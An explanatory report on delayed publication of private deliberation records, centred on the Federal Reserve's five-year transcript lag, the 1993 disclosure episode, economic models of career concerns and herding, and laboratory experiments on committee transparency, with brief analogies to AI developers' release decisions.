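# Delayed release of deliberation records: candor, accountability and AI safety decisions

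## What delayed release is and how the Federal Reserve came to it

Delayed release means keeping a full record of a private discussion and publishing it after a set number of years. Several governments do this with their cabinet papers, and a few central banks do it with their interest-rate debates. The most studied case is the US Federal Reserve, which publishes near-verbatim records of its interest-rate meetings after about five years.

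Delayed release addresses a problem for any group that makes important decisions in private. If the group publishes its record at once, members may hold back awkward questions and half-finished thoughts, but if it never publishes, outsiders cannot judge how well the members reasoned. A delay is a compromise. By the time the record is published, the decision is no longer under debate and many of the speakers have moved on. Whether this works is an empirical question, because it depends on people worrying less about a reader in five years than about a reader tomorrow.

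In this report, candor means the willingness to voice doubts, half-formed ideas and disagreement. A chilling effect is the loss of candor that occurs when people expect their words to be published. Accountability means having to answer to outsiders for a decision and the reasons for it. The lag is the time between a discussion and the publication of its record. Minutes summarize a meeting in writing, usually without naming who held each view, while a transcript is near-verbatim and identifies each speaker. A phrase such as "some members thought" doesn't identify anyone, so minutes carry much less risk for speakers than transcripts do.

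A full record also lets later readers learn why a group adopted a rule and what the group understood it to mean, which the text of a decision often does not reveal. In December 1990 the Fed's rate-setting committee resolved to "decrease slightly" the pressure on bank reserves. By the time it published those words in February 1991, it had cut its main interest rate by one percentage point, according to Todd's *A Corollary of Accountability* (2016), a Kansas City Fed history of the committee's communications. Outsiders with only the wording had little idea how far the committee meant to go. AI developers face a similar problem when they decide in private whether a model is safe enough to release, since people who later apply or judge their rules may have only the published text.

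### The committee and its meetings

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Nineteen people take part in its meetings. Seven are governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms. The other twelve are presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, whom those banks' directors appoint with the Board's approval.

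Only twelve of the nineteen vote at a time. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, the voters are the seven governors, the president of the New York Fed and four of the other eleven presidents, who take one-year turns. Chicago and Cleveland alternate, and the remaining nine banks each vote one year in three. Presidents without a vote still attend and speak, so a transcript includes their arguments too.

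The committee has long met eight times a year to decide on rates. According to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), the Fed revised its calendar in November 2026 so that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will have no rate vote, and from 2028 only six meetings a year will include a vote.

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how meetings ran under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. Participants read staff forecasts and a staff analysis of the policy options beforehand. In the first main round, on the economic outlook, staff presented their forecast and took questions, and then members gave their own readings of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing. Greenspan said fairly little in this round. In the second round, on policy, a senior official set out the alternatives without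 recommending one, Greenspan stated his preference, and the others responded. The vote that followed was usually unanimous or close to it, although members disagreed more in discussion than their votes suggest.

The economic round made up half of the words spoken at these meetings and the policy round about a fifth. Speakers could write much of what they wanted to say about the economy beforehand, but on policy they had to react to a chair who had just stated his position. Any urge to agree with him should therefore be easier to see in the policy round.

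### What the Fed publishes, and when

The Fed practises layered release, on a timetable given in the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*. It announces the decision in a short statement on the day. Three weeks later it publishes minutes, which list everyone present, give each member's vote and explain the committee's reasons, but do not attribute arguments to individuals. (Until December 2004 the public waited about six weeks for the minutes.) After about five years it releases the transcript, together with the staff forecasts and briefing papers that the members had in front of them.

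The Fed also releases in stages the economic projections that participants submit four times a year. It publishes a summary straight away and the individual projections after five years, with numbers in place of names. It releases the key that matches numbers to names after ten years for projections made between 2007 and 2015, and after five years for those made since March 2016.

The committee's secretariat transcribes an audio recording of each meeting shortly afterward and lightly edits the transcript for readability. Participants then have a few weeks to check it for accuracy. Before publication, the Fed deletes a small amount of confidential material about foreign officials, businesses and identifiable people, leaving a visible gap at each deletion.

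The Fed officially withholds transcripts for five years, but the wait is often longer because it releases each calendar year's transcripts together, with no fixed release date. It published the 2009 transcripts in March 2015, so those from early 2009 were withheld for about six years and those from December for a little over five.

The Fed says it delays release to help participants have "a candid and free exchange of views" (*What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?*). That page, last updated in 2017, put the lag at ten years for the Bank of Japan and eight for the Bank of England, both longer than the Fed's. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports a call for earlier publication.

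### How the transcripts came to light

The Fed began taping its meetings to help staff write the official accounts, not as a policy of openness. It installed recording equipment in its meeting room in 1966 and probably started taping and transcribing meetings regularly around the end of 1973. The staff worked from a typist's rough transcript, and the Fed recorded the next meeting over the old tape. When Representative Wright Patman asked for transcripts in 1975, the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, answered that the staff "routinely disposed of" them, according to Federal Reserve History's *Transparency* (2024).

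Burns changed the practice a year later, in 1976, and the committee stopped producing the detailed memoranda of its discussions that it had been publishing after five years. He suspected that somebody might one day force the Fed to reconstruct them, so he told the staff to keep the typed transcripts. Stephen Axilrod, the Fed's senior monetary policy official until 1986, later said he had sought permission to get rid of the papers, but no one would give it because President Nixon's White House tapes had made destroying recordings a sensitive matter. By the early 1990s the transcripts filled four locked drawers near the chairman's office.

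Most committee members did not know that the staff kept written transcripts of their meetings after taping over the recordings. Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, had understood that the recordings were used only to write the minutes.

Pressure from Henry B. Gonzalez, a Texas congressman who took over the House Banking Committee in 1989, exposed the Fed's stored meeting records. He had long attacked the Fed as secretive, and apparent leaks strengthened his case. The FOMC waited about six weeks to announce its decisions, but between March 1989 and May 1993 *The Wall Street Journal* reported a third of them within a week. Gonzalez wanted minutes released within a week of each meeting, and suggested videotaping the meetings and releasing the tapes after two months. In the autumn of 1993 he called Greenspan to testify alone on October 13 and invited the whole FOMC for October 19.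 He also asked every member to describe any notes or records of the meetings that they knew of.

Greenspan (1993) testified on bills then before Congress, including provisions that would have made the Fed disclose more of its decisions and discussions. His case against disclosure that year has become the standard statement of the chilling effect. Hansen and colleagues quote him as telling the House committee that FOMC members try out new ideas on one another, reject many of them and change their minds as they listen. He said they could not do this if they feared that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon be public, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

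Greenspan said "soon" when Gonzalez was proposing a lag of two months or less, so his warning does not settle what would happen with a lag of five years. In private, though, Greenspan told his colleagues that he opposed releasing any recording or transcript. Other officials feared that even a long delay would make their discussions formal and scripted.

While preparing for the hearings, Greenspan had to tell the committee about the stored transcripts. On a conference call on October 5 he mentioned that "raw materials" for old memoranda still existed, but the others did not grasp what he meant. On October 15 he said plainly that the staff held unedited transcripts going back more than ten years. Silas Keehn of the Chicago Fed replied that he would have to rewrite his testimony. Boehne protested that the rules were "different from what people have proceeded on for roughly the last 15 years".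 Greenspan said on the call that he had learned of the transcripts about a year earlier and had assumed everybody knew. He contradicted this in his memoirs, where he dated the discovery to his preparation for the hearings.

He disclosed the transcripts to Congress in his opening statement on October 19, but hardly anyone noticed. Gonzalez's questions focused on the tapes. Gonzalez opened an inquiry only after a Washington newsletter explained the story three days later. He accused the Fed of keeping "a code of silence", and the story made front pages across the country.

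By then the committee had few options. That same month the attorney general, Janet Reno, had told federal agencies to presume in favor of disclosure when answering Freedom of Information Act requests. The National Archives had strong reservations about letting the Fed destroy federal records, and Gonzalez could subpoena the papers and publish them himself. On November 16, 1993, the committee agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year lag.

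The Fed's choice of five years had little to do with evidence about candor. Several members thought three years would be enough, but Todd writes that the Fed settled on five mainly because Greenspan and others believed it was the longest period for which the Justice Department would defend them against a request for the documents. Members were angriest about breaking faith with predecessors who had spoken on the understanding that their words were private. Governor Lawrence Lindsey wanted the transcripts kept closed permanently, or failing that for 30 years, or then 29, and called five years his 26th choice. Greenspan suggested reviving the memoranda for future meetings with a lag of only three years, because speakers at those meetings would know from the outset that their positions would be made public.

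The committee could not agree that day on how to record its future meetings. Members split evenly between lightly edited transcripts, revived memoranda and fuller minutes. Greenspan also asked whether to stop recording altogether, but advised that "this is the wrong time to turn off the tape", and the recording continued. The first of the old transcripts, about 350 pages from the second half of 1988, came out in March 1994. They revealed no scandal, only members discussing the economy and often unsure about it.

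That summer, a subcommittee recommended that the Fed keep recording its meetings and publish future transcripts after five years. The full committee adopted the rule on February 2, 1995. Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chairman, presented the proposal and argued that a central bank's independence "carries with it a corollary of accountability". The members also had a more practical motive, because congressional staff had told the Fed that legislation was likely if it did not set its own policy.

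### Why researchers study 1993

The events of 1993 come unusually close to a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition of people's lives without their choosing it, so that researchers can compare behavior before and after. People who speak in confidence normally leave no record to compare with their public speech, but Burns's instruction to keep the typed copies preserved one. The transcripts of meetings before November 1993 are near-verbatim, and the people speaking did not expect anyone outside to read them. A participant who joined in 1991, writing in Forbes, called that period the time "before we knew they had transcripts". From November 1993 on, members more or less assumed that everything they said would be public in five years.

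The change also came from outside the committee, not from members' concern that their debates were going badly. Most members learned of the transcripts only weeks before the rules changed. Greenspan chaired the committee before and after the change, and researchers can study 149 regular meetings and about 5.5 million words from his tenure.

The comparison still has two weaknesses. A few members knew about the transcripts earlier, and if they were already speaking cautiously, the measured difference will be too small. Also, between November 1993 and February 1995, members did not know what the rule for new meetings would be, although publication looked very likely.

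Other events pose a bigger problem for measuring the effect of publication. In February 1994 the committee raised interest rates for the first time in five years and, at the same meeting, began announcing its decisions on the day it made them. Members talk differently when the economy changes, regardless of who will read the transcripts, so comparing averages for the years before and after cannot isolate the effect. Members have also been able to check their transcripts since 1994, whereas nobody on the committee reviewed the earlier ones, so some of the polish in the later record may come from that checking.

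## What theory predicts when speakers know they will be read later

Transcripts come out five years after the meeting, when financial markets have little use for them, so if publication changes how members speak, the reason is probably more personal. Hansen and colleagues argue that it is mainly career concerns, meaning a speaker's interest in what outsiders will later think of his or her ability. These outsiders may be politicians, people in financial markets or others in the Fed's own circle. The speaker may want a better job from them, or only their good opinion.

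Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of how people behave when they expect outsiders to judge them. The models predict that people prepare better but also slant what they say.

### Preparing for an audience

Bengt Holmström built the standard model. Nobody, including the manager, knows how able the manager is. Output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see the output but not its parts, and they pay a wage in advance equal to the output they expect. Since this period's effort can't change this period's wage, a manager who didn't care about the future would make no effort. But good output raises employers' estimate of the manager's ability, which raises every later wage.

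The employers work out how much effort a manager in that position would make and subtract it before they judge his ability. The manager has to make the effort anyway, because if he made less, the employers would still subtract the expected amount and judge him less able than he is. Hansen and colleagues take effort on the FOMC to mean the hours that members spend studying the economy between meetings. They call the extra preparation the discipline effect.

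The manager adds effort until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to future wages:

g′(a) = the sum, over s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of b^s · h_e / (h_t + s·h_e)

The left side is the cost of one more unit of effort, a. On the right, b is the discount factor, so b = 0.95 means that a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today. The other two terms are precisions, and higher precision means less doubt. Outsiders' existing knowledge of the manager's ability has precision h_t, and each new signal has precision h_e. The fraction is the weight that today's performance still carries in outsiders' estimate of that ability s periods from now. It shrinks as outsiders observe later performances.

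Heinsalu (2018) showed in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* that the sum in Holmström's published formula starts one period too early, as if effort could raise a wage the employer had already paid. The corrected formula matches the one above, which Hansen and colleagues use, and Holmström's conclusions still hold.

Newcomers feel this incentive most, as an example with b = 0.95 and h_e = 1 shows. Outsiders know only as much about a newcomer as a single performance would tell them, so h_t is also 1, and one new performance gets half the weight in their next estimate. For a veteran with h_t = 10, it gets one eleventh. Summed over all future periods, the right-hand side is 2.15 for the newcomer and 0.86 for the veteran.

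Publishing transcripts raises h_e because outsiders who once saw little more than the group's decision can now see what each member contributed. If they had learned nothing about individuals before, the whole incentive is new, and it is two and a half times as large for the newcomer as for the veteran. Hansen and colleagues base their study of the 1993 change on the prediction that publication raises the newcomer's incentive more, which they state without conditions. Under the formula, however, this depends on how much outsiders could already see. Doubling h_e from 1 to 2 adds about 0.32 to the newcomer's incentive and 0.37 to the veteran's, because outsiders know so little about a newcomer that even a noisy signal already affects their opinion a lot. Before 1993, outsiders could see Fed members' votes and speeches but not their arguments in the meeting, so the prediction is reasonable for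 the Fed. It is less reliable for a body that already publishes a good deal under members' names.

If a member's ability is fixed, the incentive to prepare eventually fades to zero, because outsiders learn what that ability is. If ability drifts, outsiders never finish learning, and in Heinsalu's corrected version the incentive settles at b(1 − m)/(1 − bm), where m is the weight outsiders leave on their old opinion. With b at 0.95 and m at 0.9, the incentive is about 0.66, so even a long-serving member has some reason to keep preparing.

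How much laziness matters at the Fed is open to dispute. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) set effort aside. They see laziness as a minor problem because members have strong staffs and know how important their decisions are. The serious problem, in their view, is whether members say what they believe.

### Agreeing with the room

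David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein gave the classic account of herding in 1990. Two advisers speak in turn, and neither knows how able he is. Able advisers tend to agree because they are reading the same facts, while poor ones are reading noise. If the second adviser contradicts the first, people may therefore suspect that he is a poor one. Under some conditions, as Iaryczower and colleagues summarize the result, he repeats the first adviser's view whatever his own evidence shows. Hansen and colleagues cite a study that fits this account, in which stock analysts with less than three years of forecasting experience strayed less from the consensus than more experienced analysts did.

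Herding of this kind requires people to speak in sequence, as they did at the Fed, where Greenspan stated his policy preference before most of the others spoke. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) shows that making everyone commit to a view at the same moment does not remove the problem.

In one model, two members decide whether to approve a project that initially looks like a bad idea. Each gets private evidence about it. A competent member's evidence is always right and an incompetent member's is worthless, but members don't know which kind they are. The public would want the project to go ahead only if both members have favorable evidence. Outsiders see only the decision. If the committee approves the project, they can infer that the members agreed, which is a sign of competence. If it rejects the project, the members may have agreed or split. If each member has a 50% chance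 of being competent, approval raises outsiders' estimate of that chance to 60% and rejection lowers it to about 45%.

Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes approve the project on conflicting evidence, when they should reject it. If they can also distort their evidence, the one who cares more about reputation will overstate the case for going ahead. Visser and Swank see this pattern in the Kennedy administration's decision to back the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. The CIA officials who promoted the plan had helped develop it, and they presented it too favorably. Arthur Schlesinger, who attended the White House meetings, later admitted that he held back his objections because he feared that, as a college professor, he would seem presumptuous in front of the heads of great institutions. The model fits the episode well, but so would many other explanations.

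The same reasoning gives members a motive to present a united front. If two members disagree, at least one must be incompetent, so once the committee has decided, even a member who argued against the decision gains by appearing to have supported it. Frederick Schultz, a former vice chairman of the Fed, described the rule as "argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public". Visser and Swank note that only 8% of the votes on FOMC policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents, although members disagreed much more in discussion.

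In Visser and Swank's model, members present a united front after the meeting, which they can do because outsiders have no record of it. A transcript takes away that option. Members who still want to look united then have to agree in the recorded meeting or settle their differences beforehand in an informal, unrecorded pre-meeting. Visser and Swank don't model this response, and remark only that transparency may give members more reason to hide their differences. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage later built a model of the Fed's own case. The journal version of Visser and Swank's paper (2007) keeps both the united front and the distorted decision among its main results.

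Some of the pressure to agree comes from inside the meeting. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed whom Visser and Swank quote, said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed tends to be milder in opposing the governors. The governors attend the meeting, so they hear any opposition immediately, whatever the Fed publishes later.

A transcript may also make people slower to change their minds, because it records every change under the speaker's name. Tajika (2017), in *Persistence and Snap Decision Making*, models an expert who makes two recommendations and gets better evidence before the second. To protect his reputation, the expert may stick to his first opinion and ignore the better evidence.

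### Standing out

The speakers discussed so far are unsure of their own ability. Experts who know how good they are may instead disagree too much. An able expert will sometimes have evidence strong enough to justify contradicting the accepted view, and a weak one seldom will. Disagreement therefore becomes a sign of ability, which gives weaker experts a reason to disagree even without strong evidence. Levy, in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision makers who care about their reputations contradict public information and other people's recommendations more than they should. Some deliberately avoid asking for advice, even when it is free.

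According to Hansen and colleagues, publicity strengthens whichever tendency a speaker already has, so speakers who don't know their own ability conform more when outsiders can see them, and speakers who do know it show off more. This makes the theory hard to test, because career concerns can explain either more or less agreement after a change in the rules. The theory makes a firm prediction only if we also know how well members know their own ability. Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes studied the problem in the laboratory, where an experimenter controls what people know about their own ability.

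Secrecy also distorts how members vote. When outsiders see only a committee's decision, they judge each member by what the group did. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, shows that this makes members lean further toward whatever the voting rule favors. For example, if a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often than they otherwise would. Revealing individual votes removes this effect and makes the committee more likely to accept reforms. According to Levy, though, a secret procedure with the right voting rule may still produce better decisions than an open one.

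Members may also have prejudices, which most of these models leave out. Iaryczower and colleagues let members differ in how much they dislike each kind of mistake, such as keeping interest rates low in a boom or high in a recession. In their model, members who want to look both competent and impartial hide their leanings when outsiders can see what each of them recommends. If a transcript shows less disagreement than a private meeting would have had, some of the missing disagreement may have come from bias that the committee is better off without.

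### When seeing less works better

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between letting outsiders see what an expert did and letting them see how it turned out. In his model, seeing the outcome does good, but seeing the action can do harm.

His example has an adviser who must say which of two equally likely states is coming, storm or calm. Half of all advisers are good. A good adviser always recognizes a coming storm, but when calm is coming his evidence is no better than a coin toss. A bad adviser's evidence is no better than a coin toss in either case. Nobody knows which advisers are good, including the advisers themselves.

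Evidence of a storm thus makes it more likely both that a storm is coming and that the adviser is good. An adviser is good with probability 3/5 if their evidence points to a storm and 1/3 if it points to calm.

Suppose the client sees both the forecast and the weather, and assumes that advisers report their evidence honestly. After a storm forecast, the client puts the chance that the adviser is good at 2/3 if a storm comes and 1/2 if it doesn't. After a calm forecast, the chance is 1/2 if the weather is calm and zero if a storm comes, because a good adviser never misses a storm. Forecasting a storm therefore makes the adviser look better than forecasting calm if a storm comes, and no worse if it doesn't. Even an adviser with evidence of calm will then forecast a storm, so the client gets a forecast that is right half the time and doesn't help identify good advisers.

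Now suppose the client sees only whether the forecast was right, as an investor might look at a fund's return but not its holdings. An adviser who was right has a 3/5 chance of being good, and one who was wrong has a 1/3 chance. The adviser can look good only by being right, so he follows his evidence and is right 5/8 of the time. With less information, the client gets better advice and also learns something about the adviser.

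The harm arises because the example is lopsided. If good advisers could also recognize calm at least three times in four, they would report honestly even with the client watching everything, and the client would only gain from seeing more. More generally, Prat finds that revealing actions is harmful when one piece of advice makes the adviser look much cleverer than the other, and useful when the two are closer. For a committee, this suggests that publicity does the most harm where members share a strong idea of what a clever person would say.

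Once the adviser has acted, the client always gains by looking, and gains most in the cases where a promise not to look would have done the most good. The Fed's old transcripts, for example, are so informative because the speakers expected no readers. Congress could draw on that kind of record only once, because later speakers would expect to be read.

Prat then considers cases where results are hard to see. For example, when a government announces a health reform, the public knows its provisions at once but waits years to find out whether it works. Until then, an official faces no penalty for choosing the fashionable plan over the one that his evidence supported. "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," Prat writes. An institution can safely show outsiders more of the action when they are more likely to see the results. He concludes that it should not reveal an action before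 its consequences are visible. Sweden's freedom-of-information law works roughly this way, since citizens have no right to the papers behind a public decision until the government has carried it out.

Prat's result comes closest in this literature to an argument for delay, but the field evidence he offers for his model is thin. He cites a finding that US pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did, even though companies question their pension fund managers closely about strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. This is consistent with his model, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

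Fox and Van Weelden argue in *Costly transparency* that even letting evaluators see the consequences of a decision can make advice worse. An expert who wants to be proved right will name whatever is most likely to be true, which is the wrong advice when one mistake does far more harm than the other. If a bridge has a one-in-ten chance of failing, an engineer who calls it safe will probably be proved right, but the city should still close it.

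### What a lag changes

None of these models includes a delay between speaking and being read. The following calculation is this report's own illustration, based on Holmström's formula. Suppose outsiders receive each record L years late and learn nothing else about the speaker in the meantime. If each period is a year, every gain in reputation arrives L years later, which multiplies the right-hand side of the formula by b^L. With b at 0.95, that factor is 0.77 for a lag of five years and 0.66 for eight. It is 0.21 for 30 years, the lag that the European Central Bank set for the minutes of its meetings before 2015.

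The Fed's five-year lag therefore leaves more than three-quarters of the incentive in place. People who plan their careers over decades still care about what happens in five years. A less patient speaker, with b at 0.90, would keep 59% of the incentive with a five-year lag and only 4% with a 30-year lag.

The urge to conform comes from the same concern for reputation, so the simplest assumption is that it shrinks by the same factor. Members would then hold back less under a long lag, but they would also prepare proportionally less. But the discount applies only to what the transcript reveals. Under layered release, the decision comes out at once and the votes within weeks, so a member who wants to look united at that point still feels the full pressure to conform. So does a member who, like Roos's young president, worries about the governors across the table.

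Delay can still lead members to speak if they care about the decision itself, because it weakens their concern for reputation without weakening that motive. Suppose that raising a doubt is worth 8 to a member, since it may improve the decision, but that she would lose 10 in reputation if the record came out at once. She stays silent. A five-year lag reduces the loss to 7.7, so she speaks. The lag also gives her less reason to prepare, but preparation is a matter of degree while speaking up is a yes-or-no choice, so a moderate lag might get her to speak and only slightly reduce her preparation. How often this happens depends on how many members are already that close to speaking.

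Delay generally favors candor over discipline only if a later reader differs from an earlier one in some way that the discount factor leaves out. Defenders of delay are right that many speakers will have left office by the time the record appears, but this supports their case less than it seems to. A member who has retired for good has little to fear from a transcript and, for the same reason, had little to gain from preparing for it. Newcomers, who have the strongest career concerns, are also the most likely to be still working when the record appears, and some will be looking for their next post.

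A better argument for delay is that information ages. Prat distinguishes the harm that publicity does to an expert's honesty from the harm that third parties do when they get the same information. A fund that reveals its trades as it makes them lets rivals copy or anticipate them, and US regulators considering more frequent disclosure judged that a lag of about 60 days would usually prevent this. A committee faces the same problem when its members want to discuss facts that could move markets. Delay can prevent this harm and preserve accountability, because the facts lose their market value quickly while the record remains just as useful for judging the people who spoke. At b = 0.95, a two-month lag reduces the incentive to prepare by less than 1%. But this argument supports a delay of months, not five years, and it doesn't apply to a member who is afraid of looking foolish.

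A reader who knows what the economy did next can tell much more from a remark than a reader on the day could, which in Holmström's terms raises h_e. If knowing the outcome doubles h_e from 1 to 2, the veteran's incentive rises from 0.86 to 1.23. It is still 0.95 after the five-year discount, so the lag makes the veteran more concerned about readers. With both changes, the newcomer's incentive falls, but only from 2.15 to 1.91.

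Whether delayed release hurts candor depends on what the member wanted to say. In Prat's model it helps, because readers who know the outcome can catch a member who voiced the fashionable view against her own evidence, and a member with a well-founded objection can expect credit for it. On that reasoning, the lag should last until the consequences appear. But the adviser in Prat's model gives a single considered answer, and the readers are perfectly rational. Greenspan was worried about rough ideas that members raise and then drop, many of which are bound to be wrong. Colleagues hear such an idea as a suggestion, but someone reading it years later may see only an error, especially if they forget what nobody could have known at the time. Kevin Warsh has made a version of this argument about the Fed. A long lag could therefore make members more willing to state a firm objection but less willing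 to think aloud.

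## Laboratory experiments on watched committees

These predictions are hard to test on a real committee because outsiders can't see how able the members are or what evidence each brought to the meeting. Two teams of economists have used the same change in FOMC debates to support different models of career concerns. In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out the evidence and decides who sees the discussion.

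*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) describes the experiment closest to the question of published transcripts. The figures below are from the paper's October 2016 draft.

### Guessing the color of a jar

Fehrler and Hughes recruited 132 students in Zurich in 2013 and put them in groups of three, each with two voters and an observer. The groups were re-formed in each of 20 rounds. A coin toss picked one of two jars, and the voters had to work out which. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held the reverse. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being well informed, which meant getting a ball certain to match the jar's color. The others got a ball drawn from the jar, which matched only 55% of the time. Voters knew how well informed they were, but their partner and the observer did not.

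The two voters first simultaneously announced a color or declined to. They then chatted on screen for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it, so blue was the status quo. After the vote, the observer learned the true color and estimated the chance that a voter was well informed. Voters earned two points for each percentage point of that estimate and nothing for a correct decision, so their only incentive was to seem competent.

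In the secret treatment (45 students), the observer saw only the group's decision. In a second treatment (45 students), the observer also saw how each person voted. In the open treatment (42 students), the observer could also follow the announcements and the chat live.

Percentage of group decisions that were correct:

| What the observer saw | Blue jar | Red jar | Overall | Overall, as the model predicts |
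|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 71.7 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Decision and votes | 84.5 | 53.9 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 84.2 | 49.3 | 66.7 | 66.2 |

The model explains the first and last rows well. When the observer sees only the decision, the two voters share one reputation and do best by pooling what they know. They go wrong only if both are poorly informed and guess wrong. When the observer sees everything, poorly informed voters want to hide that they are poorly informed, so they can't safely change their minds. A well-informed voter never needs to switch, so anyone who announces blue and then votes red reveals that he is poorly informed. Each voter therefore votes for the color of his own ball. A single ball is right 66% of the time, but two are both right only 44% of the time, so such a group will usually fail to choose red when the jar is red.

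Openness changed the kind of mistake groups made more clearly than the number of mistakes. When the jar was red, open groups were right 24.9 percentage points less often than secret groups, and when it was blue, they were right 12.5 points more often. Both differences are statistically significant. The overall difference is about six points, or 1.3 times its standard error as calculated from the draft's figures, so chance could easily have produced it.

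The evidence that openness damaged the discussion is stronger. In the secret treatment, almost everybody reported the color of their ball truthfully, and 92% told their partner how well informed they were, nearly always truthfully. When the observer read the discussion, only half said how well informed they were. Of that half, four in five claimed to be well informed, and about half of those claims were false. Among poorly informed voters, 8% also lied about the color of their ball and 10.5% declined to announce one.

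The harm from openness is easiest to see in groups where one voter knew the jar's color for certain and the other held a ball of the wrong color. When the jar was red, secret groups of this kind were never wrong, but open groups were wrong 45% of the time.

The model had predicted that these open groups would fail every time. They did better because people were more honest than the model assumes, and because 31% of poorly informed voters in the open treatment switched their vote. Switching cost them only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average when their partner claimed to be well informed. Observers were also lenient. Although a wrong vote proved that a voter was poorly informed, observers in the open treatment put the chance that such a voter was well informed at about 15%.

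### The trouble with showing only the votes

The model was least accurate for the treatment that showed votes but kept the discussion secret. It predicted the same results as under full secrecy, but the groups did about as badly as those in the open treatment. This time the well-informed voters caused the poor results, by lying about their ball 19% of the time and staying silent another 5%.

Well-informed voters had a motive to mislead their partners. Observers who could see individual votes judged each voter by his own vote and ignored the group's decision, so a well-informed voter lost nothing by misleading his partner. If he shared what he knew, his partner would vote correctly too, and a correct vote would then be weaker evidence of ability.

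In their 2015 version, Fehrler and Hughes liken this treatment to the FOMC before 1993, when outsiders could see votes but not transcripts. The treatment also bears on layered release, because delaying the transcript does not reduce a member's wish to outshine colleagues in the vote. I would not expect FOMC members to mislead one another this often, though. The experimenters re-formed the groups every round, so nobody could retaliate against a partner who had lied. Fed officials, by contrast, work together for years and care about interest rates.

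### When less sharing does no harm

An earlier version of the paper, presented in 2014, was subtitled *And Why That May Be A Good Thing*. Because red needed two votes, anything that made agreement harder favored blue, the status quo. That helps if wrongly abandoning the status quo is worse than wrongly keeping it. On the observed error rates, the open treatment does better once the first mistake is about twice as bad as the second. Observers received three points for a correct decision when the jar was blue and one when it was red. They earned slightly more from decisions in the open treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

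An AI developer that required unanimous agreement to release a model might welcome this bias toward caution, but it causes more errors than necessary. Under the theoretical model, if the two voters shared everything they knew and chose blue whenever their evidence was evenly balanced, they would be wrong 11% of the time with a blue jar, as in the open treatment, and 39% of the time with a red one instead of 56%. However, it is difficult to get people to follow such a rule when they care mainly about their reputations.

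### Other committee experiments

The harm in the jar experiment depends on voters knowing how good their own evidence is. If they didn't know, as in Visser and Swank's model, changing their minds would reveal nothing. Fehrler and Hughes argue that open committees would then do at least as well as secret ones.

*Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) tested that model with 282 subjects in Rotterdam. Pairs decided whether to approve a project that would gain 110 points or lose 120. Members didn't know their own ability, and their discussion was always private. In some pairs, members earned up to 100 extra points depending on evaluators' opinion of them, while in others that opinion didn't affect their earnings. According to the theory, when a pair's evidence conflicted, those with a reputation at stake would approve the project a third of the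 time to look competent, and the others would never approve it.

Evaluators thought better of committees that approved, so pairs with a reputation at stake had a reason to approve. But they approved on conflicting evidence no more often than pairs without one. This counts against the idea that concern for reputation pushes committees into bad projects, though not decisively, because Renes and Visser found signs that something else about the laboratory was leading the pairs without a reputation at stake to approve too often. That could hide an effect of reputation.

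They also summarize two related experiments. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023) let members differ in bias as well as ability and found that whether secrecy or openness works better depends on the combination of bias and ability. Fehrler and Janas (2021) found that experts gathered more information when the person they advised consulted them one by one, but combined it better when consulted as a group.

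*Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks* (Fehrler and Hahn, 2020) compared secret committees, open committees, and nominally secret committees whose members could leak what they had heard. The experts in the experiment had conflicting interests rather than career concerns. An expert whose side stood to lose from a project could stop it by telling the decision makers who would gain and who would lose. Members shared less when leaks were possible than under real secrecy, and the results for society were no better than in open committees. A five-year lag likewise protects candor only to the extent that members believe the record will stay closed for five years.

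### Explaining yourself to a stranger

These experiments can't show whether publication makes people prepare better. Fehrler and Hughes gave their voters the evidence without requiring any effort to get it, so their experiment could not test the discipline effect. Psychologists have studied effort more directly, mostly in people working alone, by telling some participants that they will have to justify their opinions.

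In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised one group complete anonymity and told everyone else to expect to defend their views in a taped conversation with another participant. They described this participant as liberal to some subjects and as conservative to others, and gave the rest no description. Half the subjects wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half did so afterward.

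Scorers rated these thoughts from 1, for seeing only one side of the issue, to 7, for weighing several sides against one another. Among people who wrote first, those facing a stranger whose views they did not know averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for the anonymous group. Those who knew the listener's views scored only slightly above the anonymous group, and they shifted their own opinions toward the listener's. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged 5.49 when facing a liberal and 4.37 when facing a conservative, while the anonymous group averaged 4.80.

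Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already taken a position. Their thinking was more one-sided than the anonymous group's (scores of 1.32 to 1.47, compared with 1.64) because they spent their effort defending what they had said.

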